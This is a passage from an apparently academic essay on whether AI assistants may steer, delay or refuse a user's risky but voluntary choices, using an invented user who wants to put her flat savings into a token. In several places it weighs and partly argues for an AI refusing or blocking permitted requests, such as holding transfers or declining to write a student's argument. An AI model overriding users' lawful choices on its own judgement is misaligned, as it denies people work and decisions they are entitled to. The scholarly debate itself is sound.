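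Once Ana has answered, the assistant has to stop asking. This rule is hard to apply because Feinberg wants more than a correct answer. He says someone about to start taking heroin may know the risks only dimly, and might need to meet advanced addicts to take those risks to heart. By that reasoning, an assistant could show Ana what happened to people who bought similar tokens, decide she still hasn't taken it in, and show her more. Feinberg's treatment of motorcyclists suggests a limit. He would make them sit through a safety course, with graphic films and a short written test, and then let them ride without helmets, even if they admit they are being unreasonable. An assistant could likewise give Ana one short briefing, set in advance, and not repeat it every time she wants to buy something risky.

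### Instructions given in advance

Suppose Ana made two voluntary choices. In March, after a scare, she put the money for her flat off limits. Tonight, she tells the assistant to send all of it.

The case for following the March instruction rests on Ana's sovereignty. Arneson points out in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that, on Feinberg's conception, people can give up some of their future freedom, so a past voluntary choice may bind a present one. Someone who takes out a loan at thirty still owes the money at forty, even if she now thinks the loan was foolish. If Ana could not bind herself at all, she would have less control over her life, because she could undo any of her plans on a bad night.

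The objection is that the assistant is stopping Ana as she is tonight, and she does not agree to it. If she is choosing voluntarily, the assistant is enforcing an opinion she no longer holds. The loan is also a poor comparison. A lender gave up money because of the borrower's promise, but only Ana relied on the March instruction, and the person owed a promise can usually cancel it.

A soft paternalist can resolve many of these conflicts by treating the earlier instruction as evidence about whether the later choice is voluntary. In March, Ana predicted that she would one day want to withdraw the money in a state she would not trust. If it is after midnight, she has been drinking and a friend has just boasted about his profits, her prediction seems to have come true, and the assistant has good reason to hold the money. But if she writes at noon on a Tuesday that she no longer wants a flat,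 the assistant should treat the instruction as cancelled. She may not have been calmer in March than she is now, since she had just had a scare. By Feinberg's reasoning, the choice to adopt a rule with no way out must also meet a higher standard of voluntariness, because such a rule is hard to reverse.

The instruction would be better if it included a way to cancel it, such as a request that takes effect after 24 hours. Ana would then always have the final say, but she couldn't cancel the instruction on the spot at 2 a.m. However, if a seller offers her the perfect flat and wants a deposit by morning, the delay will block the purchase the instruction was meant to protect. She might name a friend who can lift the hold, or she might accept the risk.

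Most users will never leave such an instruction. Dworkin describes an argument that could cover some of them. It holds that because we know we are all subject to depression, we would all agree to short interventions against suicide, to find out whether the person is depressed and to try to help. Such hypothetical agreement is weaker support than the instruction Ana actually typed in March, but it could still justify a brief check.

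### Judging voluntariness from text

In Mill's example, the officer who stops a man from crossing an unsafe bridge can see both the man and the bridge. An AI assistant often has only the user's words, the time, and her earlier messages. It can handle ignorance fairly well by stating the missing fact and asking whether she still wants to go ahead. Pressure is harder to detect, because someone coercing a user can also dictate her answers. Drunkenness and despair may show in a user's writing, but a cracked phone screen can also cause typing errors, and someone writing about despair may be working on a novel.

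Suppose a company has 100,000 users, 150 of whom are in a suicidal crisis, and runs a detector on all of them. The figures are invented, but they show the difficulty. The detector catches 90% of the people in crisis and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 135 people in crisis and misses 15. It also flags 1% of the other 99,850 users, or about 999 people. Of the 1,134 people flagged, only about 12% are in crisis. The general formula is

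P = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

where P is the chance that a flagged user is in crisis, b is the share of all users who are, s is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of other users that it wrongly flags. Because b is only 0.0015 here, a small f still produces far more false alarms than correct ones. To make 90% of its flags correct without missing more people, the company would have to cut its false alarms from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 6,700.

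Flagged users are still about eighty times as likely to be in crisis as users overall (12% versus 0.15%). That is enough to justify asking how the user is or showing a helpline number. Either would take a few seconds of the 999 wrongly flagged users' time and might annoy them, but wouldn't stop anyone from doing what they chose.

Asking flagged people a question also produces better evidence. Suppose that four in five of those in crisis say so when asked, and that one in twenty of the others give answers that wrongly suggest a crisis. Then 108 people in crisis and about 50 others would remain flagged, so roughly two-thirds of the remaining flags would be correct. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because a widow's account of her husband's death could mislead both the detector and whatever reads her answers.

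A lockout based only on the first flag would shut out more than seven people who are not in crisis for every one who is. It could also cut off the 135 people in crisis from a conversation they were willing to have. Reporting everyone flagged would be worse, because it could send police to the homes of 999 people who did not need them or wrongly tell their families they were in crisis, and an apology would not undo that.

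One could reply that seven needless lockouts are acceptable because death is so much worse than losing access to a chatbot. Feinberg gives this reply some support. In his earlier essay, he said that we must presume a wish for suicide to be nonvoluntary until someone shows otherwise. By 1986 he thought people's motives were too varied for that presumption, and he justified stepping in to check because the harm is so grave and final. But he was writing about people who intend to kill themselves, and the flag shows only that a user's messages resemble those of people in crisis. If a user writes that he has the pills in front of him, the assistant has far stronger evidence, and a soft paternalist could support doing more than asking a question.

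How often a detector's flags are correct depends heavily on the base rate, the share of users who belong to the group in question. If 10,000 of the 100,000 users are children, an age detector with the same error rates will flag 9,000 children and 900 adults, so 91% of its flags will be correct. The company would still be treating 900 adults as children, so it would need to give them an easy way to correct the mistake, whatever the law requires.

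### Whether the standard can be stretched

If ignorance, pressure and agitation all count against a choice, a company could find a defect in almost any decision it dislikes. In *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980), Richard Arneson describes Feinberg's rule as severely qualifying the absolute ban on paternalism that Mill intended. Feinberg quotes Arneson's objection that, on this account, people act nonvoluntarily whenever they misjudge the best means to their goals or temporarily lose sight of their most important values. Nearly all imprudent choices would then count as involuntary, and soft paternalism would permit much of what hard paternalism does. Ana wants a flat and the token is a poor way to get one, so her purchase would be involuntary and the assistant could block it.

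Feinberg replies that mistakes about facts differ from mistakes about what matters. If someone has switched the labels on the salt and the arsenic, the diner has not chosen poison, but if Ana can't decide between the flat and the gamble and chooses badly, the choice is still hers. He also rejects the circular argument that a strange choice proves the person is ill and that the illness proves the choice involuntary. He requires some other evidence of illness.

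Feinberg keeps to this view even when it is inconvenient. Laws requiring motorcycle helmets are popular and save lives, and C. Edwin Harris offered a soft paternalist defense of them, arguing that riding without a helmet is too foolhardy to be fully voluntary. Feinberg rejects the argument because people can be unreasonable voluntarily. Arneson later credited him with not adjusting the idea of voluntariness to avoid awkward cases, even though this commits him to letting Tom, the competent man who wants to die after a disappointment, go ahead.

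Arneson later objects that Feinberg relies too heavily on voluntariness, partly because doing so can permit too much interference. Some people like being impulsive. A man who races his car down a foggy road on a whim may be acting in character, and he may resent anyone who makes him stop and think. On this view, Ana shouldn't have to answer questions before she does something rash, just as countries are free to base their economic policies on delusions without their neighbours sending in troops. Arneson doesn't endorse this position, but he thinks Feinberg dismisses it too quickly. It seems right for small sums, and Feinberg's sliding standard already allows for it. When the whole flat fund is at stake, a short question would be a minor imposition on Ana if she enjoys acting on impulse, and it could protect her if she wrongly thought she would be able to sell.

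Feinberg's distinctions answer the charge that the standard can be stretched only if whoever applies it keeps to them. A company can tighten its checks without its customers noticing, and it may prefer blocking a purchase to being blamed for it. An auditor could see whether any of the people the assistant stops go on to answer its questions and buy the token. If some do, the assistant is probably checking whether they understand, but if nobody ever does, the company has in effect banned the purchase.

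## The view that a system may steer if it leaves every option open

A soft paternalist's assistant checks that Ana understands the token and, if she does, makes the transfer. In *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler and Sunstein (2003) go further, arguing that an institution may steer people toward what is good for them even when their choices are voluntary, provided it leaves every option open. The assistant could list a savings account above the token, or hold the transfer until nine unless Ana taps a button to release it. Thaler and Sunstein call this libertarian because people stay free to choose otherwise, and paternalistic because whoever arranges the options does so for the choosers' good.

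### Why some steering seems unavoidable

Their main example is the director of a company cafeteria who discovers that the order of the food affects what customers take. She has to put the food in some order. She could arrange it for the customers' benefit, at random, or to make them as fat as possible, and nobody would recommend the last two.

The same goes for defaults, which determine what happens if a person does nothing. When an American employer began enrolling new staff in its pension plan unless they opted out, initial enrolment rose from 49% to 86%. The employer can't avoid steering staff by making everyone choose, because many people would rather not choose, and requiring a choice also raises enrolment, though by less.

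The other premise is that people choose badly in predictable ways. Thaler and a colleague showed employees the projected retirement income from three unlabelled portfolios: their own and two that copied the average and median choices of their co-workers. Only 20% preferred their own to the median portfolio.

In 2003 Thaler and Sunstein wanted "better off" to be "measured as objectively as possible". In their later book *Nudge*, the standard is whether choosers are better off "as judged by themselves". An assistant that ranks the savings account first because it will probably leave Ana richer meets the first standard. To meet the second, it needs some reason to believe that she would agree if she thought it over.

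Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, doubts that steering is inevitable in any interesting sense. Every choice has some setting, but that doesn't mean anyone designed it, just as many old cities have a layout but never had a planner. He adds that many ways of presenting a choice produce much the same results. This is a good argument about governments, which can often leave things alone, but a weaker one about assistants, because a company built the software and some investment has to come first on the screen.

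Even so, the company could list investments alphabetically or ask Ana how she wants them sorted, and it doesn't have to hold her transfer. Thaler and Sunstein accept that some steering is avoidable, such as moving desserts to a separate counter so that diners have to get up for them. They defend it by arguing that some diners would eat a dessert put in front of them but would welcome a little help resisting it. The case for holding Ana's transfer must rest on the same kind of argument.

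### Choice engines

A cafeteria treats all its customers alike, which can go badly wrong. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) describes research on graphic warning labels for sugary drinks. The labels had less effect on people with poor self-control, who needed them, than on others. The average person in one large sample would have paid about a dollar not to see them. A label can therefore make the average diet healthier and still leave people worse off overall.

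Sunstein's remedy is the *choice engine*, a tool that learns about a person's circumstances and preferences and then recommends what to choose. Someone buying a laptop might give a budget, a maximum weight and a minimum battery life, and get back a few suitable models. An engine that uses AI could also correct for *present bias*, the tendency to care too little about one's future. Sunstein cites a study in which car buyers valued a dollar of future fuel costs at only 16 to 39 cents on the purchase price. An engine could show buyers the running costs and rank cars as good, better and best, with the rest of the market still available on request.

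In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) argues that such engines can respect autonomy and dignity as well as improve welfare. He insists on a high degree of freedom of choice because people care about different things, and he thinks personalisation helps to respect that freedom.

Suppose Ana's assistant works this way. Its records include the flat and the four late-night orders she cancelled. When she asks for the token, it shows her that the issuer can block sales and how much longer she would have to save if the price went to zero. It puts a smaller stake at the top of the screen, with her original order just below. It also offers to hold the order until nine, with the hold selected by default. A customer who has never cancelled an order would see the warning about sales but no hold.

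Sunstein worries about engines that have too little information about the user, share human biases or work in their makers' interest. He wants lawmakers to update consumer protection against deception and manipulation, and suggests restricting hidden fees and options that are clearly worse than another on offer. He leaves open whether designers should count as fiduciaries, who must by law put the customer's interests first. These safeguards would help if the company earned a commission on the savings account, but they offer much less guidance on how hard an honest company may push.

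### When a delay stops being a nudge

A nudge has to be "easy and cheap" to avoid, a requirement of Thaler and Sunstein's that Dung (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, quotes. Whether a hold qualifies depends on how Ana can get out of it. Let *v* be what it is worth to her to buy now instead of at nine, and *k* what it costs her, in time and trouble, to cancel the hold. If she is paying attention, she will cancel whenever

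v > k

With a one-tap button, *k* is close to zero, so the hold stops only purchases she doesn't mind postponing. If she has to phone a helpline and wait twenty minutes, *k* might be 30 euros, and the hold works like a 30-euro fee for buying at night. If she can't lift the hold, she bears any change in the price. On an order of 20,000 euros, a 5% rise by nine would cost her 1,000 euros.

Sunstein's scale of paternalism extends beyond nudges. He calls an engine moderately paternalistic if it puts real obstacles in the way of some choices, such as "are you sure" questions and several required clicks, and highly paternalistic if it forbids choices or makes them exceedingly difficult. One extra click is still a nudge, but as the obstacles grow, the company can no longer argue that Ana could easily have ignored them, and it needs another justification.

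The formula also depends on Ana knowing about the hold. Defaults work partly because people don't get around to changing them, and at 2 a.m. she may fall asleep believing she has bought the token. When she places the order, the assistant should tell her about the hold on the same screen.

Thaler and Sunstein suggest that designers who can't measure welfare directly might pick the arrangement that the fewest people opt out of. But people also rarely opt out when the cancel button is well hidden. A company could learn more by turning the hold on by default for half its users and letting the other half switch it on themselves. If 90% of the first group keep it and 80% of the second switch it on, most users probably want it. If only 5% of the second group switch it on, most of the people who keep it in the first group do so out of inertia.

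### How well nudges work

The case for steering also depends on its doing some good, and researchers have become less confident about that. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudging and found an average effect of *d* = 0.43. The statistic is

d = (m₁ − m₀) / s

where m₁ is the average result with the nudge, m₀ the average without it, and s the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ. If results follow a bell curve and we pick one nudged and one un-nudged person at random, a *d* of 0.43 means that the nudged person does better about 62% of the time. With a useless nudge, the figure would be 50%.

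But studies that find a clear effect are more likely to be published. If ten teams test a useless reminder and only the two luckiest publish, the reminder will look useful. Mertens and colleagues allowed for a moderate amount of this publication bias, which lowered their average to 0.31. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues thought the bias was severe and reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022). They combined several statistical models of the bias and gave most weight to those that best predicted the results. Because some studies reported several results, they also ran the analysis with only the most precise result from each study.

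| Kind of nudge | Uncorrected *d* | Corrected *d* | Corrected *d*, most precise results only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Nudges about finance (all kinds) | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Maier and colleagues' overall result is less decisive than their conclusion that no evidence remains that nudges work. The data fit about equally well with a real average effect and with none, and the most precise results slightly favour an effect. The evidence against information nudges is much stronger. This suggests that a warning may do little to change what Ana does, while a hold that is on by default has a better chance.

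The average effect of zero for finance is hard to reconcile with the jump in pension enrolment, especially as other researchers found similar jumps at other companies. Averages may be the wrong measure. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that both the original and the corrected averages are meaningless because they combine results that cannot be compared. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) likewise points out that an average doesn't show the effect of any particular nudge.

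Dung describes a comparison by DellaVigna and Linos that avoids much of the publication problem. They obtained the results of all 126 trials run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for public bodies. The average nudge changed behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, against 8.7 points in academic studies. Among 100,000 users, 1.4 points is 1,400 people, which could well justify an extra line of text that is easy to add, but it gives little reason to be confident that the line will stop Ana.

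These averages also don't show how well a personalised engine would do. Sunstein expects it to reach the people whom general nudges miss, which is plausible, but an engine that misreads its users could just as well steer the wrong people.

Dung rejects the view that weak nudges are less objectionable because they hardly threaten anyone's autonomy. He argues that when a nudge works less well, its benefits shrink but some of the objections to it do not. If the company conceals why the savings account comes first, it conceals just as much from a customer who ignores the ranking. His argument seems right about secrecy, but it is less convincing if the complaint is that nudges lead people to act on desires that aren't their own, because a nudge that leaves Ana unmoved has not done that.

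### Steering that people don't notice

The legal scholar Karen Yeung uses the term *hypernudge* for steering by systems that draw on data about each person and keep adjusting what they present. This can be harder to notice than where a cafeteria has put the fruit. An assistant might learn that Ana ignores warnings about risk but hesitates whenever it mentions the flat, and so bring it up every time. She would have trouble recognising this as a technique because to her it looks like an ordinary conversation about her plans.

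Koralus adds that personalisation makes steering harder for the public to criticise. People can argue about a warning label that everyone sees, but they have no common experience to discuss when each customer sees something different. A general notice that the assistant may contain nudges would be about as useful as a cookie banner. He considers this a problem for Sunstein's own view that officials who nudge owe people transparency.

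One reply is that the assistant can explain its nudges. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-regulation, reports that people are just as susceptible to a nudge when they are told about it, though their susceptibility depends on whether they already wanted the option. The assistant could therefore say "I've set a hold because you cancelled your last four orders." This probably wouldn't make the hold much less effective, and Ana would know what to dispute.

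However, the same finding means that disclosure won't protect her much from an engine that steers her badly. Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026) themselves warn in *Algorithmic Harm* that personalisation by algorithms can harm consumers, especially unsophisticated ones. A setting that turns the steering off would help those who think to use it. To protect the rest, an outside auditor could compare what the engine showed to thousands of customers. This would also restore some of the common ground that Koralus fears the public will lose.

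### Preferences that depend on the presentation

The promise to make Ana better off by her own judgement assumes that she has one. Thaler and Sunstein (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, say that people's preferences are often "ill-formed" and that defaults and framing inevitably influence their choices. This supports the claim that some steering is unavoidable, but makes it harder to say where people should be steered. If Ana keeps the hold when it is on by default and doesn't turn it on when it is off, neither response shows what she wants. Thaler and Sunstein would normally favour the option that most people would choose if asked, but they admit that this is circular when the majority's choice depends on the default.

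*Brave New Nudge*, Brendan McCord's Cosmos Institute essay replying to *Liberal AI*, makes a related objection. Sunstein's engine steers people toward what they would choose if they were well informed and unbiased, which requires deciding what counts as a bias. Ana's enthusiasm for a gamble could be present bias or a considered taste for excitement. McCord argues that if the engine classifies it as a bias, the engine has set the standard by which it corrects her, and she may feel that she has found out what she really wants.

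This objection is strongest where preferences are unsettled, and many are not. Koralus, a critic of nudging, says that large framing effects are hard to find and that some fade as people gain experience. The engine could also check how settled Ana's preference is by asking her at noon whether she wants night-time orders held, and on another day whether she wants them carried out at once. If her answers agree, it has a fairly solid preference to serve. If they conflict, it shouldn't claim to know her real wishes. It would do better to let her decide each time, with neither answer selected in advance, though she may find the question a nuisance.

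### What happens to people's judgement

Koralus is mainly concerned about how steering affects the way people find things out. Mistakes in markets and science get corrected because many people try different things and respond to what happens. For much of the twentieth century, employees could accept their employer's pension without much thought, and that habit served them badly when pension arrangements changed. Default enrolment in index funds, which hold a broad slice of the stock market, may suit most people today, but it also keeps them from thinking about how they invest, and the economy could change again.

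A choice engine that advised people on most of their decisions would take this much further. Its users would seldom consider options that its model of how the world works ruled out, so fewer of them would discover when the model was wrong. Sellers would also learn to exploit the engine's criteria, as they already do with search engines. Token issuers, for instance, might redesign their products to score well on whatever the engine measures.

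Koralus grants that people face too many choices to weigh them all, and that defaults do not in themselves undermine autonomy. Learning about tokens by losing the money for her flat would also cost Ana a lot. His argument counts mainly against a single engine that applies fixed criteria to everybody. It has less force if people can choose among engines that rank things differently and can see how each one does it. He would prefer AI that asks questions and helps users inquire for themselves, as Socrates did. That sounds useful for deciding whether to buy a flat, but exhausting for small purchases such as toothpaste.

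McCord's essay describes how an option can stay open in name only. Each time the engine chooses better than Ana would have, she has more reason to defer to it. The more she defers, the less practice she gets, and the further her judgement falls behind the engine's. After ten years she can still reject any recommendation, but she may no longer have a basis for doing so. This worry draws on Mill's second argument for liberty, that people develop their faculties only by choosing. McCord thinks Sunstein pays too little attention to that argument.

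As evidence, he cites a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice assignments but 17% lower on exams they took without it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the students were supposed to be learning a skill, whereas Ana may never need to pick an investment unaided. People hand over their tax returns to accountants without becoming less free. But a client needs to understand enough to notice when an accountant is doing a bad job, and Ana needs at least that much understanding to know when to overrule her assistant. The assistant could help her keep it by occasionally asking for her own choice before showing a ranking. Users who find this annoying should be able to switch it off, although they may be the ones who need it most.

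## The view that a large enough benefit can outweigh a refusal

Suppose the hold runs out at nine and Ana confirms her order. She has slept, she knows that the issuer can block sales, and she expects the token to end up worthless. She still wants to put all 20,000 euros she has saved for a flat into it. Soft paternalists would now make the transfer, and so would Thaler and Sunstein. Hard paternalists think the assistant may still refuse if refusing would do her enough good.

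### Means that defeat one's own ends

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Sarah Conly bases her case for coercion on the aims people already have. Someone who hopes to see her grandchildren grow up may keep smoking. Conly argues that if people reliably choose means that defeat their own ends, stopping them respects those ends better than standing by. In a passage that Ben-Moshe quotes, she allows interference only for the sake of people's "actual values", rather than values others wish they held. Conly might therefore stop Ana because Ana wants a flat and is about to make it unaffordable, but not because saving is prudent.

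This argument works even if Ana's choice is voluntary. Feinberg held that a person who weighs her own aims badly still chooses voluntarily, and Conly can accept this and support stopping the transfer anyway.

But the argument works only if Ana ranks her aims in a settled order. Dworkin's example of correcting a person's means is making her wear a seat belt if she "really prefers safety to convenience". Most drivers do, and a belt takes away almost nothing they care about. Ana may care about excitement as well as the flat. The token is a terrible means to the flat if she says she wants that more than anything, but if she says she has thought it over and would rather have the bet, the token is a good means to what she wants, and Conly's argument gives the assistant no reason to refuse.

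Someone who believes in Ana's sovereignty will say that the choice of means belongs to her too. A hard paternalist can answer that we value choosing our own means mostly because it tends to get us what we want. That is true of booking a train but less true of saving for a home, where doing it her own way may be part of what Ana wants.

### Pope's seven conditions

Conly's argument identifies the right kind of benefit but leaves open how large it must be. Pope (2003), in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, weighs a person's good against her self-determination, and he finds some support in Feinberg's change of mind. In 1986 Feinberg insisted that sovereignty is all or nothing, so that even a trivial interference violates it. By 1988 he allowed that a person's own good is always a relevant reason for restricting her, though one of very slight weight. He compared this to the fact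 that people weigh more than mice, although an unusually fat mouse could outweigh a very small premature baby. Feinberg called the concession trivial, and it probably changes few verdicts, but it means that he and Pope now agree that a benefit has some weight and disagree about how much.

Pope holds that restricting a substantially autonomous choice for the person's own good is justified if and only if:

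1. strong evidence shows that each of the other six conditions holds;
2. the aim is to protect her from significant harm;
3. her autonomy interest in the conduct is low, or is high but irrational;
4. no morally preferable and less restrictive alternative, such as soft paternalism, would achieve the aim;
5. the restriction is very likely to work;
6. the harm it prevents outweighs the harm it causes;
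7. it restricts her no more than necessary.

Ana took years to save 20,000 euros, so losing it would harm her significantly, while losing 40 euros would not. The assistant has already warned her and held the order overnight, but it could still offer to send 2,000 euros and hold back the rest. Refusing the order looks like the mildest way to protect her only if she turns down that offer.

An override must also be likely to work. The assistant's refusal to buy the token probably won't stop Ana if she can buy it through her bank's app in five minutes, but it will if only the assistant can sign transfers. The requirement is therefore easiest to meet where Ana depends on the assistant most, which is also where a refusal takes the most away from her.

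A refusal can also harm Ana. The token might rise, and she would miss the gain. She might also stop telling the assistant what she is planning, or switch to a product with fewer safeguards, and then nobody would warn her about the next token. Even a justified refusal should apply only to this order and leave the rest of her account open.

People will disagree most about her autonomy interest. If she is buying the token only because a friend boasted about it, and would soon have forgotten it, her interest is low. If large bets have always been part of how she lives, her interest is high, and the assistant has to show that the choice is irrational. "Irrational" should not mean "unwise", because the assistant could then override any choice it rates badly. On a narrower reading, the choice is irrational if it conflicts with something she herself ranks higher, which brings the condition close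 to Conly's argument.

The demand for strong evidence is stricter than it looks. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that each of the other six conditions holds, and that they are independent of one another. The chance that all six hold is then

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

or little better than a coin toss. To be 90% sure of all six together, the assistant would have to be about 98% sure of each. The conditions are not really independent, since a grave harm is also more likely to outweigh the costs of preventing it, so the true figure would be somewhat higher. Still, an assistant that applied Pope's test honestly would refuse very few transfers.

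### Three grounds for the same refusal

The weighing also depends on what counts as Ana's good. A company could judge it by a standard she may not share, such as her expected wealth. By that standard, the refusal is right whatever she cares about, because the token will probably cost her everything. Ben-Moshe calls this *external* paternalism. His example is a doctor who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness who has refused it, because society at large thinks the patient's religious beliefs are mistaken.

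He contrasts this with the case of Mr. R., a father of three who breaks his neck in a riding competition and is left paralysed from the neck down, needing a ventilator for life. A few days later, with his mind clear, he asks the doctors to disconnect it. Two years earlier, he had imagined such an accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern thinks that the trauma has cut him off from the values he has long lived by, and that the doctors should not yet do as he asks.

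The intern's reasoning is *internal* paternalism because it judges Mr. R.'s request by Mr. R.'s own values. Ben-Moshe distinguishes between the values of a person's *true* self and those of her *ideal* self. Her true self consists of her deepest commitments, and the evidence for it lies mostly in her past. Her ideal self is who she would be if her judgements were more coherent or she could fully imagine her options. Evidence for it lies mostly in the future, though contradictions in what she says now can hint at it. Mr. R. would be contradicting himself in this way if he said he wanted to die at once but also wanted above all to see his son's wedding next year.

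The two selves can disagree. Mr. R. made his earlier statement as a healthy man who had never been paralysed, so the self now asking to die may be the one who can best imagine life on a ventilator. Ben-Moshe admits that identifying either self is difficult. He says the intern may delay granting the request but must not interfere with Mr. R.'s ability to think it through. If Mr. R. talks it over for an extended period and still wants to die, the doctors should accept that he means it.

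Ana's assistant has similar evidence. She told it in March to keep the flat money out of her reach, has saved for years, and has cancelled four orders like this one. This suggests that the flat belongs to her deeper values. An internal paternalist could refuse the transfer this morning and talk to her about it, but would have to give way if she still wanted the token after a week of these conversations. If she had no such history and had always preferred gambling to owning things, the internal paternalist would make the transfer straight away, while the company that goes by expected wealth would still refuse.

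Ben-Moshe thinks internal paternalism is easier to justify, and might even count as soft paternalism, because it protects people from choices that are not fully their own. That seems too generous for a system that knows Ana only through her records. Anyone who wants to overrule her can claim that the outcome they prefer is what she really wants, and she cannot easily prove otherwise. The requirement to give way eventually guards against this misuse, and a refusal without an end date would not meet that requirement.

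A third possible ground for refusing Ana is her future autonomy. Some philosophers, Pope notes, would weigh her present choice against her later ability to choose, without considering her welfare. Losing the flat fund would close off some options, but she would still have her job, her health and her judgement, so this is a weak reason. It would be much stronger if she were borrowing at a ruinous rate and would owe most of her salary for ten years, or if each bet made it harder for her to resist the next.

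Feinberg saw no difference in principle between overriding a person to protect her future options and overriding her to protect her health or money. He counted all of these as part of her good, so overriding her for their sake violates her sovereignty. He seems right about that. But if the company appeals to future autonomy, it doesn't have to judge whether a flat is better than a gamble, as it would on the other two grounds.

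### Building up the capacity to choose

Concern for people's future autonomy also supports judging an assistant by whether its users get better at deciding for themselves. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) describe autonomy within a particular area, such as medicine or finance, as depending on *skilled competence*, the ability to make informed judgements in that area, and on forming values there that are really one's own.

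People can lose competence or never develop it. Buijsman and colleagues describe financial professionals who reported that as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to do the work unaided. In another study, an AI tool helped students give each other concrete and relevant feedback, but their comments became shorter and more generic once the researchers removed it. This shows that the students relied on the tool, but not that it left them worse at giving feedback than they would have been without it.

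Suppose a student asks an assistant to work out the argument of her philosophy essay. The capacity-building view favours declining and asking her questions until she has an argument of her own. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial in which students with an AI tutor learned more, in less time, than students in a classroom that used active-learning methods. The designers had built the tutor to leave the reasoning steps to the students. The trial did not include a tutor that gives answers, so it cannot show that this feature caused the gains, but the result fits with Bastani's finding that students who had practised with ChatGPT did worse in exams taken without it. The paper also reports a worry in medical education about "never-skilling", in which trainees who rely on AI from the start never acquire the skill.

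Declining overrides the student's request, and whether that is justified depends on what else she wants. If she has said that she wants to learn to argue, the assistant is putting her stated goal ahead of a passing wish, which *Positive Alignment* recommends in some cases. If she is a nurse who needs a few lines for a colleague's leaving card, the assistant should just write them. Buijsman and colleagues accept that many losses of skill are harmless. A programmer who can no longer code alone may have lost nothing important if she produces better software with AI. Calculators have made most of us worse at mental arithmetic, but this rarely matters because calculators almost never fail and their serious errors are easy to spot. AI systems fail more often and their failures are harder to notice, so people need enough skill to catch the mistakes.

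By the same reasoning, most overrides are a bad idea. When the assistant blocks Ana's order, she gets no practice judging tokens, and she may come to rely on the assistant to stop her.

Buijsman and colleagues would rather change the AI's role. In a Swedish breast-cancer study, one radiologist and one AI system read each scan independently, and a flag from either was enough to send the patient for further tests. This detected more cancers than the usual two radiologists and saved work, while the radiologist kept practising the whole skill. Ana's assistant could ask for her decision and reasons before giving its own view, and the two could discuss any disagreement. *The role of digital literacy in maintaining autonomy in AI decision-support* (2025), a later article by the same three researchers, argues that the AI's role remains crucial even when the system tells users how uncertain its outputs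 are.

Values are harder to protect than skills, because people may not notice them changing. Buijsman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people wrote posts about social media with help from a language model deliberately biased for or against it. Their posts and the opinions they gave afterwards both leaned toward the model's position. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their own view, and 30% when it didn't. The experiment covered one topic over a short period, so it is only weak evidence of the effects of years of use.

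Internal paternalism has a problem if the assistant helped shape the values it appeals to. If it has spent six years praising home ownership, some of Ana's attachment to the flat may come from the assistant, which would then refuse her transfer in the name of her deepest values. Buijsman and colleagues propose that a change in someone's values can be authentic only if that person can become aware of it. They recommend "positive friction", meaning pauses and prompts that make people reflect, though they concede that researchers don't yet know how well it works. A company relying on Ana's deeper values would at least have to show her which ones it had recorded and when they had changed.

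### Care as a form of respect

People who would leave Ana alone usually appeal to respect. The philosopher Robin Dillon describes a different kind of respect, *care respect*, which requires us to respond to people's needs and help them achieve their ends. Seymour, Binns and colleagues (2022), in *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems*, compare this with the Kantian view that we should not override someone's choice even if we think she is mistaken about her own interests. Care respect starts from the fact that people depend on one another and, in Dillon's phrase, "make and unmake each other as persons". An assistant that Ana talks to every day already shapes her, so it cannot simply leave her alone.

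Seymour and colleagues mention that this could be read as permission to pursue Ana's needs against her stated wishes, but they add that advocates of care respect do not favour paternalism as such. They also warn designers not to confuse needing help with wanting it. Guiding a visually impaired person without asking may be considerate, but it disregards her ability to manage for herself. Some people want larger type but will not use a setting labelled "for the visually impaired".

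Care respect explains well why the assistant would be failing if it carried out Ana's order without a word. It requires attention to her in particular, to what the flat means to her and why she is so restless this month. It gives much less guidance on what the assistant should do once she has listened and still wants the token. Since care is supposed to serve her ends, among other things, it seems to imply that the assistant should help her, perhaps with visible reluctance.

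### Who defines flourishing

*Positive Alignment*, whose authors include employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI systems should support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. The paper compares a good assistant to a doctor or lawyer, whom we consult because their judgement is better than ours, but who leaves the final choice to us. It calls this relationship *scaffolded autonomy*. It also distinguishes "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to hold them to their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. Some people may want a system that follows instructions, and others should be able to choose one that pushes back.

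These ideas justify fewer refusals than they might seem to. A lawyer can advise against a settlement, or stop acting for the client, but she cannot prevent the client from signing. If Ana chose an assistant that pushes back, knowing that it might block transfers, she consented to the refusal and it is not paternalistic. A refusal is hard paternalism only if she did not choose such an assistant, or if the assistant goes further than she agreed. *Positive Alignment* gives no rule for those cases. It leaves open whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should define flourishing, and to whom a system's makers must answer if it fails.

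The difficulty appears in all four families of theory that the paper describes. If a good life is a pleasant one, the assistant should weigh Ana's week of excitement against the misery that follows. If it means getting what one wants, the assistant has to decide which of her wants counts. Some philosophers think certain things, such as friendship or achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them, and a company might add financial security to that list. Others think flourishing means exercising virtues, in which case the purchase could show a lack of self-mastery or, less plausibly, courage. *Positive Alignment* would combine all four, but someone still has to decide how much each one counts before the assistant can refuse anything.

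### One provider and many users

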